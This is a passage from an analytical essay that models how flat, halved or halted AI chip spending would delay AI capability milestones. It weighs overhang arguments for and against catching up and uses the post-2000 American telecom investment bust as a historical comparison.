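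If software progress slows in proportion, overall progress runs at 51% of its normal speed, because the stock grows at 51% of its normal rate on a logarithmic scale. Over three years, this causes a delay of about a year and a half.

The higher figures are probably more accurate. If software progress depends equally on research staff and experiment compute, and hiring continues, the delays eventually reach 1.2 years for flat spending, 1.6 for halved spending and 2.5 for halted spending. Software keeps falling further behind for a while after chip purchases recover, because experiments are still smaller than they would have been without the slowdown.

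The table also assumes that the stock grows 2.5-fold in the first year after three years of flat spending, which would require companies to spend 3.6 times as much as the year before. If spending instead returned to growing 1.9-fold a year, the stock would take several years to regain its old growth rate. The eventual delay would then be 1.0 years instead of 0.7 if software were unaffected, and 2.1 years instead of 1.5 if software slowed in proportion.

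The reference case may overstate how fast spending would grow without a slowdown. It assumes annual spending rises sevenfold in three years, from about $1 trillion to $7 trillion. If spending would instead have grown 25% a year, keeping it flat for three years would delay capability milestones by about three months, assuming the slowdown doesn't affect software progress.

### Which assumptions matter most?

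The next table again gives the delay in years, but changes one assumption at a time. Software progress is still assumed to be unaffected by the loss of computing power.

| Assumption | Flat spending | Halved spending | Halted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software improves 2-fold a year | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 9% of chips fail each year | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
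| Every chip lasts exactly three years | 0.8 | 1.1 | No chips left |
| Slowdown lasts one year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slowdown lasts five years | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The rate of software progress is the most uncertain of these. Whitfill and colleagues give a range of 2-fold to 37-fold a year, and halted spending causes a delay of 1.7 years at the low end and seven months at the high end. As before, the rate doesn't affect the delay if software progress slows in proportion to computing power.

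Chip failures at 9% a year add only about two months even when purchases stop.

Longer slowdowns cause more delay per year, at least when spending is flat. The first year adds two months of delay and the fifth adds three and a half, because the stock grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

### Why published delays are so much longer

If progress never reverses during a three-year slowdown and returns to its old speed afterward, the slowdown can delay a milestone by at most three years. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a seven-year delay because growth in their forecast never returns to its old speed and because the milestone is still far off when the slowdown begins.

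If progress becomes *N* times slower for *L* years and then recovers, the delay is:

L × (1 − 1/N)

If it never recovers, the delay depends on *D*, the years of full-speed progress still needed when the slowdown began:

D × (N − 1)

In the simplified version of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, progress becomes three times slower. If progress returned to its earlier pace after three years, their seven-year delay would shrink to two years.

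The same is true of other models. In *Slowdown After 2028*, growth in training compute becomes 3.7 times slower and stays that way into the 2040s. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a lasting tenfold loss of computing power makes progress about six times slower. The table applies both formulas to a milestone that would take five years to reach at full speed.

| Model | Slowdown factor | Delay if it lasts three years | Delay if it never ends |
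|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, simplified | 3 | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, training compute only | 3.7 | 2.2 years | 13.5 years |
| Tenfold loss of computing power | About 6 | 2.5 years | 25 years |

These models measure different things, and the last one compares a developer that loses chips with one whose chip count stops growing. Still, their estimates differ by only half a year for a temporary slowdown, compared with 15 years for a permanent one.

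Growth in computing power may slow permanently even without a spending slump. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the world's AI computing power has historically grown 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. It projects that growth will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that chip factories need. Any earlier loss of chips would then take longer to make up. If computing power grew only 1.25-fold a year after the three years of flat spending, and would have grown that slowly without the slump too, the delay would be a year instead of eight months.

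### The case for catching up

The calculations so far assume that developers never make up the delay. Some people instead expect unusually fast progress after a pause, because developers could quickly use whatever had accumulated in the meantime. They call this accumulated potential an overhang.

*Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, contrasts two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer returns to that curve as soon as a pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause delays progress by exactly its own length. The post places the truth somewhere between the two. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same computing power would have been. If it would not have been much weaker, computing power was the main thing missing, and a developer that suddenly got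 more of it could catch up quickly.

Catching up is easiest when a pause stops research but chips keep arriving. In Gan's model of takeoff, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it uses half anyway, it has four times as much computing power for research as the original schedule required, so its research starts out twice as fast. This advantage shrinks over time, because the developer reaches later levels of capability sooner after starting than it would have on the original schedule, so its computing power has had less time to grow. By Gan's equation, a takeoff that would have taken 18 months takes just over 11, so the 12-month pause delays its end by only about five months.

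A spending cut leaves developers much less to catch up with afterwards, because the chips they would have bought were never made. AI Impacts similarly notes that overhang clearly doesn't apply to a policy that makes computing power more expensive.

Chips might still get cheaper while companies aren't buying them. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* argued that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, which would require computing power per dollar to quadruple every year. If it grew 30% a year, as in the reference case, a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much after three years, or 3.3 times as much at 49% a year. Even so, a company that returned to its old budget after a three-year halt could multiply its stock of computing power 2.7-fold in the first year, slightly more than in the reference case.

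Software ideas that researchers miss during a slump could also accumulate and be found afterward. Suppose software depends equally on staff and experiment compute, and hiring continues through a three-year halt in spending. Software would then end up at about a third of its reference level. If developers suddenly received all the missing chips, software would at first improve more than eightfold a year, and they would recover over half of the lost software progress within a year.

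But even after three years of falling prices, the missing chips would cost about 8.5 times the annual pre-halt budget. Buildings already under construction would help, but Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time suggests that such a large expansion would still be slow.

### The case against

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where outside events stopped progress and the technology then caught up. It found no good example.

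The land speed record came closest to catching up with its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Cars then broke the record repeatedly for two years using jet engines that aircraft makers had developed in the meantime, although they didn't quite reach the old trend. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the pause in record-breaking didn't slow engine development. AI companies, by contrast, are the main buyers of the advanced chips they depend on, so a long halt in their purchases could also slow improvement in the chips.

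A reader replied that many technologies lack an overhang because they are limited by their own research, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. This objection to the historical comparison is fair if AI chips keep improving during the pause, which is more likely if a law limits training than if chip sales collapse.

Staff and investors may also leave. AI Impacts thinks that after a ban, venture capital could return quickly, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to recruit again. A reader of Todd's newsletter expects a crash to reduce the number of people joining the field. If staff left during a slump, software progress would fall further behind than in the example above, where hiring continued.

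*Cruxes for overhang* argues that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth the size the year before. It also lists ways AI progress leads to further progress, such as by earning revenue, attracting talent, producing useful data and persuading investors to spend more. A developer that stops improving its AI loses some of each, so according to the post, a full catch-up is even less realistic than the simple models suggest.

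How much of the delay is made up therefore depends heavily on how the slowdown ends. AI Impacts expects overhang to cause a burst of progress only if a restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it. A law could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress. But governments often replace a ban with milder rules. In 1974, the American National Academy of Sciences temporarily banned research on recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the next year. An investment slump has no official end date, so it ends only when enough investors decide to fund expansion again.

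### The telecom bust

American telecom companies went through such a slump after 2000. According to the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) from USTelecom, an industry association, broadband providers' capital spending rose from $55 billion in 1996 to $118 billion in 2000, then fell 52% to $57 billion in 2003. Most of the decline came in 2002.

Broadband spending stopped falling after three years, but it didn't return to its old growth rate. It took until 2013 to pass its 1998 level. The highest figure since the bust is $102 billion in 2022, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024. The shortfall is larger still in real terms, because the series doesn't seem to be adjusted for inflation. USTelecom's *Latest Data Show Broadband Investment Surged in 2013* (2013) gave almost the same figures for the early years.

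Few people in the industry expected this. *'04 recovery*, an article in the trade magazine Lightwave, says that for two years people kept saying the recovery was "one year out". The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, reported in 2003 that analysts and executives didn't know how long recovery would take but expected fewer suppliers to survive. Keefe (2004) estimates that telecom manufacturers and service companies lost a net 401,900 jobs between December 2000 and December 2003.

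If AI spending followed the telecom path from its peak, with chips improving 30% a year and none retiring, the slump would look fairly mild after three years. If spending then returned to its old growth rate, the delay would be limited to ten months if software progress were unaffected, or 1.8 years if it slowed in proportion. But if spending stayed on the telecom path, the 1,000-fold milestone would be 17 months late if software progress were unaffected and about seven years late if it slowed in proportion.

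There are good reasons to think AI spending would recover faster than telecom spending did. Telecom companies had built for demand that didn't exist. The mathematician Odlyzko explains in *What caused the telecom crash* that many believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased fiber miles fivefold, and new equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while total network demand grew about fourfold.

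The Dallas Fed put use of the long-distance telecom network below 3% of capacity in April 2001. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that the price of one type of ten-year line contract had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. With so much unused fiber, carriers had little reason to build more. AI companies were short of chips in 2026, so an AI slump caused by high interest rates or nervous investors might end sooner than telecom's did. A slump caused by disappointed customers would be more like telecom's.

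Internet traffic kept growing through the telecom bust. Estimates from the Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, collected in *Internet traffic*, show American backbone traffic doubling in both 2001 and 2002 and reaching more than 22 times its 2000 level by 2006. This is weak evidence that AI would keep advancing through a slump, because traffic could grow by using the network's ample spare capacity. Better AI models require more computing power or better software, and developers already use most of their chips heavily. Telecom traffic is more comparable to the use of existing AI models, which could keep growing even if the next models were late.

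The fiber itself was less useful than people often assume. Odlyzko's impression in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) is that carriers never used much of the fiber they laid around 2000, because better fiber came on the market. Companies had often installed four conduits, the pipes that hold cables, but filled only one, and some later pulled the newer fiber through the others. Odlyzko had no solid data on how common this was.

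Idle chips would be worth less than idle fiber. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* points out that newcomers could buy cheap fiber that lasted for decades, but AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. It cites Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, who doubts that heavily discounted three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge the largest companies, because those companies could afford the latest hardware. TechCentral.ie's *The AI boom's infrastructure problem* adds that idle servers still use electricity, although an owner could switch them off.

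Data center buildings and their power connections are more like the empty conduits, since companies could use them for newer hardware once spending recovered. Investors would still have to pay for the chips, which make up most of the cost.
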